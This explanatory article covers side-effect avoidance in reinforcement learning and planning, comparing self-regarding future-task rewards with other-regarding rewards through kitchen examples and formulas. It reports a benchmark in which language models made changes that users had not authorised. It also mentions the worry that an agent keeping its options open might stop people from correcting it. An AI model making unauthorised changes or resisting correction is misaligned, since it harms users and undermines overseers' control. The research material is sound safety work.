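# Avoiding side effects: guarding an agent's own future tasks or valuing other agents' future return

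## Side effects, value functions and the two kinds of added reward

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change to the world that an agent's stated objective neither requires nor forbids. Some side effects are harmless or welcome, but an agent that finds an efficient way to do its task can damage something the designer cared about and left out of the objective. One family of remedies adds a reward for keeping the agent able to do other tasks later. Another adds a reward for what people or other agents can still gain after the agent has acted.

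*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot cook in a shared dormitory kitchen whose objective is to produce a meal quickly. The robot makes the meal but leaves behind a dirty pan, an empty milk carton and traces of an ingredient to which the next student is severely allergic, so that student cannot cook. The robot has not malfunctioned, because its objective covered only the meal.

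Leaving the pan out of the objective has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. The agent compares plans by a single number, which the state of the pan doesn't affect, so it will leave the pan dirty if that saves any time at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly makes the agent indifferent to the rest, and the agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. The paper's example is a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path.

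A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but a room contains many other things a robot could break, short-circuit or scratch. Designers usually patch the reward as bad behaviour appears. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) observe in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this misses whatever nobody foresaw or noticed. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to look for a general remedy. Side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), and they tend to be bad on average, since the way people have left a room often reflects how they want it.

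Something similar happens with language models that work in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and compared every change a model made with a list of the changes the user's request authorised. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change that was not on the list, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. In about half of those runs, people outside the organisation could see the unauthorised change. Among runs counted as meeting the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but this includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks where the model should have asked a question. The benchmark set no goal for those tasks and counted it as met whatever the model did. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised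 change. The benchmark does not measure harm, but even the lower figure means that a check on task success alone would pass some runs with unauthorised changes.

### Rewards, returns and values

Both remedies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The *state* is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next, including where the cook stands, what is in the fridge and whether the pan is clean. An *action* takes the world from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards. A *terminal* state ends the task, and no reward follows it.

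Suppose each action brings a reward of −1, a common way to make an agent finish quickly, and the cook needs six actions to make soup and leave the kitchen. Its return is then −6. Washing the pan takes one more action and lowers the return to −7, so an agent that maximises return leaves the pan dirty.

Designers often *discount* later rewards by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become about −4.7 and −5.2. The gap shrinks because the extra action comes late and so counts for less, but the order stays the same.

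The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from each state onward if it follows a certain policy. At the start of the task above, without discounting, the value is −6 under the policy that leaves the pan and −7 under the policy that washes it. The *optimal* value function assumes the best available policy, so here it gives −6. A *Q-value* is the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Once the soup is on the table and the cook only has to leave, the Q-value of leaving is −1, and the Q-value of washing the pan first and then leaving is −2. Many learning algorithms estimate Q-values from experience and pick the action with the highest one.

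A value therefore depends on the reward, the state of the world, and who will act in it.

### Task reward plus a weighted term

The crudest way to discourage side effects is to penalise the agent in proportion to how far the world has moved from its initial state. Amodei and colleagues see two faults in this. The agent would resist change from any source, including other people's actions. The measure of distance also depends on how the designer describes the world, so a spinning fan could count as either constant or always changing.

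Value functions can avoid the problem with the fan, because they register a change only if somebody can now achieve less, or more, than before. The other fault is harder to remove. An agent that earns reward for keeping possibilities open may try to stop other people from closing them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes food away from a person who is eating it. They call this *interference*, meaning that the agent departs from a *baseline*, such as doing nothing, to earn the added reward rather than to do its task.

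In their simplest versions, both families of remedy have the same form:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{task}}(s,a,s') + \beta\,F(s')$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, and $s'$ is the state after it. The auxiliary reward $F$ depends on the state in which the agent leaves the world, and the weight β sets how much that counts against the task. With β = 0 the original objective returns. With β too large the agent may neglect its task altogether, which is why Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest weight that still allows the agent to finish. The simplest auxiliary reward is an average over possible value functions,

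$$F(s') = \sum_i P(i)\,V_i(s')$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that the $i$-th value function is the relevant one. Individual proposals vary this: some pay the term only when the task ends, some compare the result with a baseline, and some subtract a penalty where others add a bonus.

The two families differ in whose value functions go into the sum. A *self-regarding* term uses those of the acting agent, the learner whose reward the designer is writing. For example, the future task reward of Krakovna and colleagues rewards the agent for remaining able to reach possible goal states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises any change, up or down, in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Such designs are still in use. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism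 through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages the negative changes an action causes across several Q-functions.

An *other-regarding* term uses the value functions of agents other than the acting one. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) proposed such a term, weighted by what they call a *caring coefficient*. The other agents' value functions need not be optimal, since those agents may be people who follow their own habits.

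The future task reward adds its full term at the end of the task and a fraction 1 − γ of it at every earlier step. Without discounting (γ = 1), the earlier additions vanish, and both rewards add something only when the agent finishes. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues show in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the same work, that the two formulas then coincide if the weights match, the future task reward has no baseline, and every value function in the sum belongs to the acting agent. In that sense, the self-regarding reward is a special case of the other-regarding one. It is a limiting case, though, because Krakovna and colleagues define their reward for discount factors below 1. At exactly 1, their reward would depend on whether the agent can still reach a goal but not on how long that would take.

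The dirty pan example shows how the choice of value function can matter. Suppose the next task in the kitchen is to fry an egg, which takes four actions with a clean pan. If the cook leaves the pan, the soup dries on. A student needs three extra actions to scrub it, while the robot, with its stronger arm, would need one. Let the weight β be 0.5, with no discounting and the auxiliary reward given once, at the end.

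| | Pan washed | Pan left dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Return from making the soup | −7 | −6 |
| Robot's own value for the egg task | −4 | −5 |
| Student's value for the egg task | −4 | −7 |
| Total with the self-regarding term | −9 | −8.5 |
| Total with the other-regarding term | −9 | −9.5 |

With the same kitchen, task and weight β, the robot does better by leaving the pan if the sum includes its own value function, and by washing it if the sum includes the student's. The self-regarding term can also protect the student in this example, but only when β is above 1, while the other-regarding term does so whenever β is above one third.

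### Whose loss counts

The case for looking beyond the agent goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody with no part in the activity that causes it, such as pollution from a factory. "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it," they added. Ideally, they wanted the agent to understand all the other agents, including humans, and avoid harming their interests. They thought practical systems with a rich enough model for this were still a long way off, which may help explain why researchers turned to proxies that require no such model.

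The remark covers the case in which everyone agrees, but it helps less when people disagree. Say the cook opens a window to let out the steam. One student is glad of the fresh air, but another, who is studying beside the window, gets cold. Someone dislikes this side effect, so the exemption does not apply, yet "avoid harming their interests" does not settle the matter either. Whether a closed window would harm the first student depends on the baseline, which could treat fresh air as something the student already had or as something the cook could have provided. If both students stand to lose something, the designer needs a way to weigh one loss against the other.

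Alamdari and colleagues take up the remark and add that a positive effect for one agent may be a negative one for another. They count as negative those side effects that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents. Unlike the neutral definition of a side effect, this makes explicit that the harm must fall on somebody. The designer must still choose which agents to consider. A *bystander* is anyone whom the agent affects but whose return is left out of its reward. An other-regarding term can have bystanders too, such as the student by the window if the term includes only people who cook. Under a self-regarding term, everyone else is a bystander, and their losses enter the reward only to the extent that they coincide with a loss of the agent's own abilities.

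Most experiments on these rewards use gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves around a small grid. These experiments can isolate the incentive a reward creates, but which incentive matters in practice depends on the setting. The pan example depended on a difference in ability, so one thing to establish is whether the agent and the people around it can do the same things with the same effort. Timing also matters. In the model of Alamdari and colleagues, the others act only after the acting agent has finished, which fits a cook who leaves before the next student arrives but not one who shares the kitchen with others at dinner time.

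When resources are scarce, people's possibilities compete, and it is not obvious what preserving them means. Students can take turns using a clean pan, but milk that one student drinks is gone for the next. Each term also requires knowledge, either of the tasks the agent may face later or of what other people want and can do. Alamdari and colleagues explicitly set aside how an agent would form a realistic picture of other people's value functions. Before the reward can be computed, somebody has to decide which people the sum includes and how much weight each of them gets.

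## The case for counting other agents' future return

Alamdari and colleagues count a side effect as negative when it impedes someone else's future wellbeing or agency, so they conclude that the reward should include other agents' expected future return. The acting agent's own expected return can be a misleading guide to side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that ends its task still holding a screwdriver, which helps it with its next repair but hinders everyone else who needs the tool. A reward term based only on the robot's own future return gives it no reason to put the screwdriver back and may even reward it for keeping it.

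In a 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues also included passive or reactive processes such as the climate and waterways. The published version refers only to agents, most notably humans. That makes the formula easier to apply, because a river has no goals from which to derive a value function.

### One learner among people with fixed habits

In their model, only the acting agent learns. The other agents act after it has finished and follow fixed policies. The acting agent cannot reward or control them.

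A more common approach to several agents in one environment is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which all the agents learn to act together. Alamdari and colleagues deliberately avoided it because, they argue, an artificial agent in many real settings cannot compel people to cooperate consistently and rationally, or at all. A considerate robot should therefore work even if its housemates don't try to adapt to it.

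Assuming that the other agents never change their policies also keeps the mathematics simple, because the acting agent can treat them as part of its environment and use an ordinary single-agent algorithm. In their workshop paper, Alamdari and colleagues first trained the other agents on their own tasks, which fixed those agents' policies and supplied their value functions. They then trained the acting agent.

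A fixed policy does not account for the way people adapt. A student who finds the pan dirty every evening, for example, might buy a new one and lock it away. The strict order of events is also a simplification, though the 2021 preprint notes that a household robot that works while the residents are out comes reasonably close to it.

### The reward and its three forms

The acting agent receives

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\[4pt] \alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(\mathcal V,P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

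Here $r_1$ is the task reward, $\mathcal V$ is a finite set of possible value functions, and $P$ gives the probability of each. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the task reward and the other agents' future return, respectively. If $\alpha_1=0$, the agent ignores its own task reward. A negative $\alpha_2$ would make the agent try to leave others worse off, a misuse that Alamdari and colleagues warn about.

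The functions in $\mathcal V$ could belong to different people, be guesses about one person, or each combine the values of several people. The designer need not say how many people there are or what actions they can take. The others don't have to start from exactly the state where the agent stopped, since $V(s')$ can average over starting points, such as the doors through which the next student might enter.

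Alamdari and colleagues propose three versions of $F$:

$$F_{\text{expected}}=\sum_{V\in\mathcal V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{worst}}=\min_{V\in\mathcal V:\,P(V)>0}V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{loss}}=\sum_{V\in\mathcal V}P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

The last one compares the final state with the initial state $s_0$ and takes the lower value, so it counts losses and ignores gains.

To see how they differ, suppose the robot cook has finished with the kitchen's only good knife and can leave it in any of three places with equal effort. The next cook is equally likely to be Ana, who works beside the stove, or Ben, who works at the far table. Each step gives either cook a reward of −1.

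| Where the robot leaves the knife | Ana's value | Ben's value | Expected return | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the drawer, where it was | −4 | −9 | −6.5 | −9 | −6.5 |
| Beside the stove | −1 | −10 | −5.5 | −10 | −7 |
| On the windowsill | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −8 |

Using the expected return, the robot leaves the knife beside the stove, because Ana gains three steps and Ben loses only one. This version rewards an agent for helping people as well as for not hindering them, so it may go out of its way to do them favours.

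If the robot considers only the worst case, it puts the knife on the windowsill, and Ana loses three steps so that Ben can save two. Any probability above zero counts the same, so the robot would do this even if Ben cooked one evening in a thousand. The 2021 preprint suggests this version for avoiding rare disasters. But because the version ignores how likely each possibility is, one far-fetched guess about somebody's goals can determine what the agent does.

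With the loss-only version, the agent leaves the knife in the drawer. The comparison with $s_0$ applies to each value function separately, so Ana's gain cannot make up for Ben's loss, but it can make up for another loss of her own. The preprint notes that the agent's best solution may still be to cause some harm and do just enough good to balance it, as when a robot breaks Ana's grater and then grates her cheese. If the designer has merged Ana and Ben into a single value function, one person's gains can also offset the other's losses.

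The initial state is a crude baseline because it again gives the agent a reason to resist changes it did not cause, such as milk spoiling. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the agent's state with the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have reached after the same number of steps. Alamdari and colleagues leave such baselines to future work.

### Separate weights, and skills in place of values

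A single distribution runs together how likely a person is to have a certain goal and how much that person counts. The per-agent version in *Be Considerate* separates them. It numbers the agents, with the acting agent as number 1, and gives agent $i$ a caring coefficient $\alpha_i$ and a set of possible value functions $V_j^{(i)}$ with probabilities $P(V_{ij})$. The reward on reaching a terminal state becomes

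$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

and at every other step it is still $\alpha_1 r_1$. The sum includes agent 1, so $\alpha_1$ now weights both the current task and the acting agent's own future.

Alamdari and colleagues also suggest looking only at whoever would be worst off, an idea they take from the maximin or "Rawlsian" rule in welfare economics. The preprint gives the formula, which replaces the sum over agents with

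$$\gamma\,\min_i\;\alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

Unlike the worst-case return, this averages over the guesses about each person before taking the lowest result. Because the coefficients are inside the minimum, their effect depends, oddly, on whether returns are positive or negative. If returns are negative, as they are when every step has a penalty, a higher coefficient lowers a person's weighted return and makes the agent more likely to attend to that person, whereas if returns are positive, it raises the weighted return and makes the agent less likely to do so.

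Another version does without value functions. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a ready-made skill that consists of a policy, a rule for when it ends, and an *initiation set*, meaning the states in which it can start. If $\mathcal O$ is the set of initiation sets of the skills others may want to use, the addition at the end of the task is

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{I\in\mathcal O}P(I)\,\mathbb 1_I(s')$$

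where $\mathbb 1_I(s')$ is 1 if the skill can start in $s'$ and 0 if it cannot. When all the skills are equally likely, this is proportional to the number that remain available. Alamdari and colleagues describe $\alpha_2$ as a budget for how much task reward the agent will give up to keep a skill usable. With five equally likely skills, $\alpha_2=10$ and no discounting, the agent will take up to two extra steps, at a cost of 1 each, to keep one more skill available.

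This is closer to agency than to wellbeing. It requires less knowledge, but a skill counts in full no matter how many steps it takes the student. A combined version multiplies $\mathbb 1_I(s')$ by the value $V(s')$ of using the skill. That works if values are positive. If every step gives a reward of $-1$, a usable skill adds a negative number instead of the zero added by an unusable one, so the agent would get more reward by making the skill impossible to use.

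### The future task reward as a special case

In the future task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, each possible task $i$ consists of reaching a goal state, which pays 1. Its value is $V_i^*(s)=\mathbb E[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$, where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the acting agent needs by the best route. Let $q_i$ be the probability of task $i$, and let $\bar V(s')=\sum_i q_i\,V_i^*(s')$ be the average value over all the tasks. Without a baseline, the agent receives its task reward plus a weighted share of this average:

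$$r_K=r_1+\beta\,c(s')\,\bar V(s')$$

The share $c(s')$ is 1 when $s'$ ends the task and $1-\gamma$ at every earlier step.

The derivation by Alamdari and colleagues begins by removing discounting. With $\gamma=1$ the factor $1-\gamma$ is zero, so $r_K$ is just $r_1$ until the task ends. The other-regarding reward, in its expected-return version, becomes $\alpha_1 r_1$ before the end and

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\alpha_2\sum_{V\in\mathcal V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

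at the end. Now set $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=\beta$, and let $\mathcal V$ contain only the acting agent's own functions $V_i^*$. Two tasks can have the same value function, and $\mathcal V$ lists each function once, so the probabilities of such tasks have to be added together:

$$P(V)=\sum_{i:\,V_i^*=V}q_i$$

With this choice, $\sum_V P(V)V(s')$ equals $\sum_i q_iV_i^*(s')$, and the two rewards agree at every step.

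The per-agent version gives the same result if $\alpha_1=1$ and every other coefficient is zero. $\beta$ must then also be 1, because $\alpha_1$ weights the task and the agent's future equally.

The result extends to baselines. In a deterministic environment, Krakovna and colleagues' reward with a baseline uses the value of the agent's state or the value of the reference state, whichever is lower. If the reference state is $s_0$, this matches the loss-only version. In their method, the reference state changes over time under the default policy. But if that policy is to do nothing, and the world changes only when the agent acts, the reference state stays at $s_0$ and the two versions match.

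The condition on discounting matters because it changes which effects the future task reward is sensitive to. With $\gamma=0.9$, the future task reward adds a tenth of its term at every step before the last, so a robot that blocks the pantry for fifty steps and then clears it loses some of that reward along the way. The other-regarding term depends only on the final state, so the temporary blockage would not affect it. At $\gamma=1$, the future task reward is also insensitive to temporary blockages and to how long a goal would take, so the special case is less sensitive than the reward Krakovna and colleagues tested.

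The algebra does show that a clean comparison is possible. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues keep the formula fixed and replace the other agents' value functions with the acting agent's own. Both versions subtract 1 per step and use no discounting, so the experiments test the effect of whose value functions the agent counts, but they don't test the future task reward as published.

The other-regarding formula is more general, but that does not show that the design is better, because a more general formula allows more bad choices as well as more good ones. The bad ones include those in which the agent has the wrong idea of what people want. Restricting the sum to the agent's own value functions has a practical advantage, because an agent can learn from experience what it is able to do. Krakovna and colleagues also give every possible goal state the same probability, which requires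 no knowledge of anyone's plans. Which design protects people better depends on two things that are not in the equations: how similar people's abilities are to the agent's, and how well the agent knows those people.

### An agent that would rather not finish

An agent may prefer never to finish its task, because it receives the other-regarding term only at the end. Suppose the robot earns 3 for finishing the soup and can wait without penalty. The next student's value is −7 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.5. Finishing brings $3-3.5=-0.5$ and waiting forever brings 0, so the robot stays in the kitchen. This doesn't help the student, who cannot start until the robot has left.

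Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem goes away if there is no discounting, every step of the task has a negative reward, and at least one policy is *terminating*, meaning that it reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from any state. Every optimal policy for the augmented reward then also finishes with probability 1. If an optimal policy had some chance of going on forever, the negative rewards on that path would add up without limit and its value would be minus infinity. A terminating policy has a finite value, so the first policy could not have been optimal.

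The argument fails under discounting because the total penalty for waiting is bounded. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of −1 per step adds up to only −10 if the robot waits forever. If the robot could finish in one step but the weighted term $\alpha_2F$ were −20, finishing would bring $-1-0.9\times20=-19$, so waiting forever would be better.

The proof also requires $\alpha_1$ to be positive, because otherwise the agent's steps carry no penalty, and the other agents' values to be finite. With a penalty per step and no discounting, a student whose meal has become impossible would have a value of minus infinity, so the designer has to cap the loss. Alamdari and colleagues state the result for the expected return, but the proof assumes nothing about $F$ except that it is finite, so it covers the other versions too. The result guarantees only that the agent eventually finishes, and an agent with a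 large $\alpha_2$ may still spend a long time on favours first.

The future task reward largely avoids the problem because it also rewards the agent at each step before the task ends. An agent that stays in the same state forever receives $(1-\gamma)\beta\sum_i q_iV_i^*$ at each step. With discounting, these rewards add up to $\beta\sum_i q_iV_i^*$, exactly what it would receive for ending the task there. A designer could reward other agents' future return on the same schedule, which would remove the incentive to stand still, though the agent would then also care about the states it passes through.

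### The same idea in symbolic planning

Klassen and colleagues applied the idea to symbolic planning, where a program uses an explicit model to search for a sequence of actions instead of learning by trial and error. They used STRIPS, a standard format in which a state is a list of the facts that are true, each action adds and deletes facts, and the goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. As in the reinforcement learning work, one agent carries out its plan and another acts afterwards.

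The simplest measure in this setting counts the facts that a plan changes beyond those the goal requires. Two other measures are based on what other agents lose. A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could reach some goal at the start but can no longer reach it by any means. A *policy side effect* occurs when a particular policy would have reached the goal at the start but no longer does. A plan's score is the sum of the weights assigned to the lost goals or failed policies. In the slides for their talk, Klassen and colleagues explain that a weight can stand for how likely someone is to pursue a goal, or for how important it is to keep the goal reachable even if nobody is expected to pursue it.

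Their main example is a truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it cuts off all three goals. It can clean at most three squares, enough for the beaver to reach the tree and the raccoon to reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a different path than it had planned. With this cleaning, the truck's plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

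The raccoon's detour corresponds to a choice of value function in the reinforcement learning version. An optimal value function gives the return people would get if they found the best remaining route, so it resembles the measure based on goals. A value function for people's actual habits is closer to the measure based on policies, and it drops when a habit stops working. Habits also depend on what people know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the concern to changes in knowledge and belief. For example, a robot might rearrange the kitchen cupboards, and the residents would no longer know where things are.

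To find plans with the lowest score, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into one that existing planners can solve. In the new problem, after the acting agent reaches its goal, the planner must check off each of the other agents' goals. It acts as each agent in turn, starting each time from a saved copy of the state. If it reaches the agent's goal, it checks the goal off without penalty. Otherwise, it checks the goal off and adds the goal's weight to the plan's total penalty. Klassen and colleagues prove that the plan with the lowest total penalty begins with a plan for the acting agent that has the lowest possible score. A similar translation works for policies.

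They tested this on the truck example and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains. The agents in these domains are hoists that store crates, aircraft that carry passengers, and robots that paint floor tiles (Klassen and colleagues, technical appendix). The totals below cover ten of the twelve problems because the other two are copies of one problem with irrelevant objects added.

| What the planner minimised | Policies that stopped working (of 52) | Goals out of reach (of 27) |
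|---|---|---|
| Length of the plan only | 40 | 6 |
| Number of changed facts | 33 | 4 |
| Policies that stopped working | 11 | not reported |
| Goals out of reach | not reported | 1 |

As expected, planners did well on the quantity they minimised, and Klassen and colleagues caution that the counts depend heavily on the details of each domain. The results for changed facts are more informative because they show that fewer changes do not always mean smaller losses for other agents. In the truck example, minimising changes reduced them from 17 to 13, but all three animal goals remained unachievable. In one floor-painting problem, it reduced them from 6 to 2 but made a goal unachievable that ordinary planning had left achievable.

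Planning to preserve goals took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, not counting the translation, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. It takes longer because the planner has to find a plan for the acting agent and, in effect, for every other agent too. The method also looks only one goal ahead and assumes that the other agents wait their turn.

Another limitation is that the translated problem assigns no cost to the acting agent's ordinary actions. The truck would take a detour of any length to save one goal, whereas the caring coefficients in the reinforcement learning version limit such detours. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, criticise the earlier work for ignoring this trade-off and combine a plan's cost with a weighted count of the facts it changes. In one satellite task, weighting changes heavily reduced them from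 8 to 3 but raised the plan's cost from 9 to 12.

Such conflicts were uncommon in Pozanco and colleagues' benchmark of 1,847 tasks. With equal weight on plan cost and changes, their faster method, which only approximates the number of changes, found a less disruptive plan than ordinary planning in 120 of the 867 tasks that both solved. Their exact method solved only 123 tasks, compared with 948 for ordinary planning. Because their approach counts changed facts, it could also choose a plan like the truck's, which changed less but still blocked every animal.

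### From side effects to pluralistic alignment

In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues presented the same reward as a step towards *pluralistic alignment*, which aims to make AI systems fit a diversity of human values. They hold that an agent should pursue its goals in a way that helps to maximise the collective's social welfare, and that it should protect other agents' ability to act where their welfare depends on achieving their own goals. In their view, the agent need not conform to other people's preferences or to social norms, though these are useful tools or by-products in some settings.

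This requires more than the 2022 definition of a negative side effect did. A robot that puts the knife back in the drawer impedes nobody, but leaving the knife beside the stove would have produced a higher total return. The loss-only version therefore suits the older aim, while the expected return suits the newer one, at least if social welfare means the sum of everyone's returns.

The formulas are otherwise unchanged, and the paper reuses an earlier experiment instead of adding new ones. It adds ways to combine people's values. The numbered agents can now stand for subgroups, and a voting method can merge the value functions within a subgroup into a collective one. The paper also suggests the *generalised Gini* rule, which gives larger caring coefficients to those with lower expected returns. If Ana and Ben both use the kitchen, the best place for the knife is still beside the stove when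 the worse-off student has a weight of 0.6 and the other has 0.4. The total is then −6.4, against −7 for either alternative. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the windowsill is best.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that a system may sometimes be able to treat different people fairly only over a longer period, with turn-taking and queuing as models. Ana could have the knife beside the stove one evening, and Ben could have it at the far table the next. The reward for a single task depends on the state in which that task ends, so unless the state includes a record of earlier evenings, a robot that maximises expected return will leave the knife beside the stove every time.

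## When the agent's own abilities stand in for other people's

A self-regarding term contains no value function for Ana or Ben, but it can still protect them. If the robot may later cook the same meals as Ana in the same kitchen, with the same reach and the same idea of where things are, anything that makes cooking harder for her also makes it harder for the robot, and the robot loses reward for causing it.

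The match is exact if six conditions hold:

- The robot's possible future tasks are the ones the other person will want to do, with the same probabilities. A robot that only ever makes soup has no use for a cake tin.
- The two have the same physical abilities, and each action costs them the same.
- They can get into the same places. A robot with a master key loses nothing by leaving a tool in a locked room.
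- They know the same things. After moving the scissors, the robot knows where they are.
- They start from the same place. A tool beside the charging station is handy for the robot and for nobody else.
- They use the world in turn. If Ana and the robot both want the stove now, the robot can cook perfectly well while standing in her way.

The robot may still protect someone whose abilities differ from its own, because protection depends only on whether their two value functions rise and fall together. Suppose Ana needs five more steps than the robot for every task, whatever the state of the kitchen. Any change to the kitchen then changes the number of steps each of them needs by the same amount, so the robot protects her as well as it would protect someone as fast as itself.

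### How far the two losses can differ

The following bound comes from a short calculation rather than from any of the papers discussed. Let $V_A(s)$ be the agent's value for some task in state $s$, and $V_B(s)$ another person's value for the same task. Suppose the two never differ by more than $e$, so that $|V_A(s)-V_B(s)|\le e$ in every state. Let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the kitchen as it was and $s'$ the kitchen as the agent leaves it. The agent's loss is $L_A=V_A(s_{\text{ref}})-V_A(s')$, and the other person's loss $L_B$ has the same form. Then

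$$L_B-L_A=\big[V_B(s_{\text{ref}})-V_A(s_{\text{ref}})\big]+\big[V_A(s')-V_B(s')\big]\le 2e$$

The factor of 2 is there because the person may start with an advantage of $e$ over the agent and end up with a disadvantage of $e$.

In the dirty pan example, the robot's and the student's values are equal with a clean pan and 2 apart with a dirty one, so $e$ is 2. The robot loses 1 by leaving the pan, so the bound on the student's loss is 5. The student actually lost 3. Since constant differences are harmless, we can tighten the bound by adding a constant to one of the functions. Adding 1 to the student's values lowers $e$ to 1 and the bound to 3, which equals the student's actual loss.

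The bound also limits what a higher weight can achieve. Say the agent could restore $s_{\text{ref}}$ but would save $G$ in task reward by leaving $s'$ instead. With a self-regarding term of weight β, it leaves $s'$ only if $\beta L_A\le G$, so the other person loses at most

$$\frac{G}{\beta}+2e$$

Raising β shrinks the first part and leaves the second unchanged. If a change makes the task impossible for the person but not for the agent, no finite $e$ exists, so the bound provides no guarantee.

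### An agent that does the later work itself

In one setting, the agent's own abilities are the right ones to count. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers a designer who knows the true reward function and an agent that doesn't. At some random time the designer reveals the function, and the agent pursues it from then on. The problem is how the agent should behave while it waits.

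Let $\mathcal D$ be the agent's probability distribution over reward functions $R$, and let $p$ be the chance, at each step, that the designer reveals the true one. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent behaves optimally while waiting if it maximises its return from

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[R(s)\big]+p\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s)\big]$$

with the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The first part is the reward the agent expects on its present information. The second is a self-regarding term, since $V_R^*$ is the return that the agent itself could get from $s$ if $R$ turned out to be the true function. If $\mathcal D$ gives every goal state the same probability, the result is approximately the future task reward of Krakovna and colleagues.

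One of the paper's examples is an empty restaurant that expects customers but does not know what they will order, so it benefits from being ready to make many dishes. The customers never enter the kitchen. Similarly, the designer in the model only communicates and never changes the state of the world, so people get everything through the agent. This fits a household robot that does all the cooking, but not the dormitory, where a student will use the stove next.

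Turner and colleagues themselves warn that it may be a bad policy for an agent to keep its own options open when it shares its environment with people. The agent might stop them from correcting it, because a correction would prevent it from pursuing its current objective.

### Four scenarios in a shared kitchen

Alamdari and colleagues test the first two conditions most directly, in a set of small experiments. In each, an acting agent prepares a meal in a gridworld kitchen, and another agent then uses the kitchen for its own task. The added term has the same weight as the task reward, and the acting agent knows for certain what the next agent's task will be.

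The experiments compare the task reward alone with the two versions of the added term. In one version, the acting agent judges the next agent's task by its own value function, and in the other, by the next agent's. The table gives the extra steps each agent took compared with doing its task from the initial state without considering anyone else. A negative number means the agent took fewer steps.

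| Scenario | Task reward alone (acting, next) | Self-regarding term (acting, next) | Other-regarding term (acting, next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the acting agent takes ingredients from the fridge. If it leaves the door open, the remaining food spoils and the next agent cannot finish its task. The two agents have the same abilities, so the acting agent could not do that task with spoiled food either. Either added term makes the acting agent use one step to close the door.

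In Peanut, preparing the food contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most cooks, but the next agent has an allergy and can cook only if the acting agent disinfects the kitchen, which takes two steps. With the self-regarding term, the acting agent stops after cleaning. It has no allergy and can cook equally well in a clean or a disinfected kitchen, so the second step reduces its reward by 1 and adds nothing to the self-regarding term. Raising the weight β would therefore not help here, although it would with the dirty pan.

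The harm in the salt example is smaller, but the agent could have avoided it with no extra effort. The next agent needs the salt shaker back on the shelves, and putting it there takes the acting agent one extra step under either term. The acting agent is tall, so with the self-regarding term it may choose the top shelf. The shorter agent then needs an extra step to get the salt down. The other-regarding term leads the tall agent to choose a shelf that the shorter agent can reach more easily.

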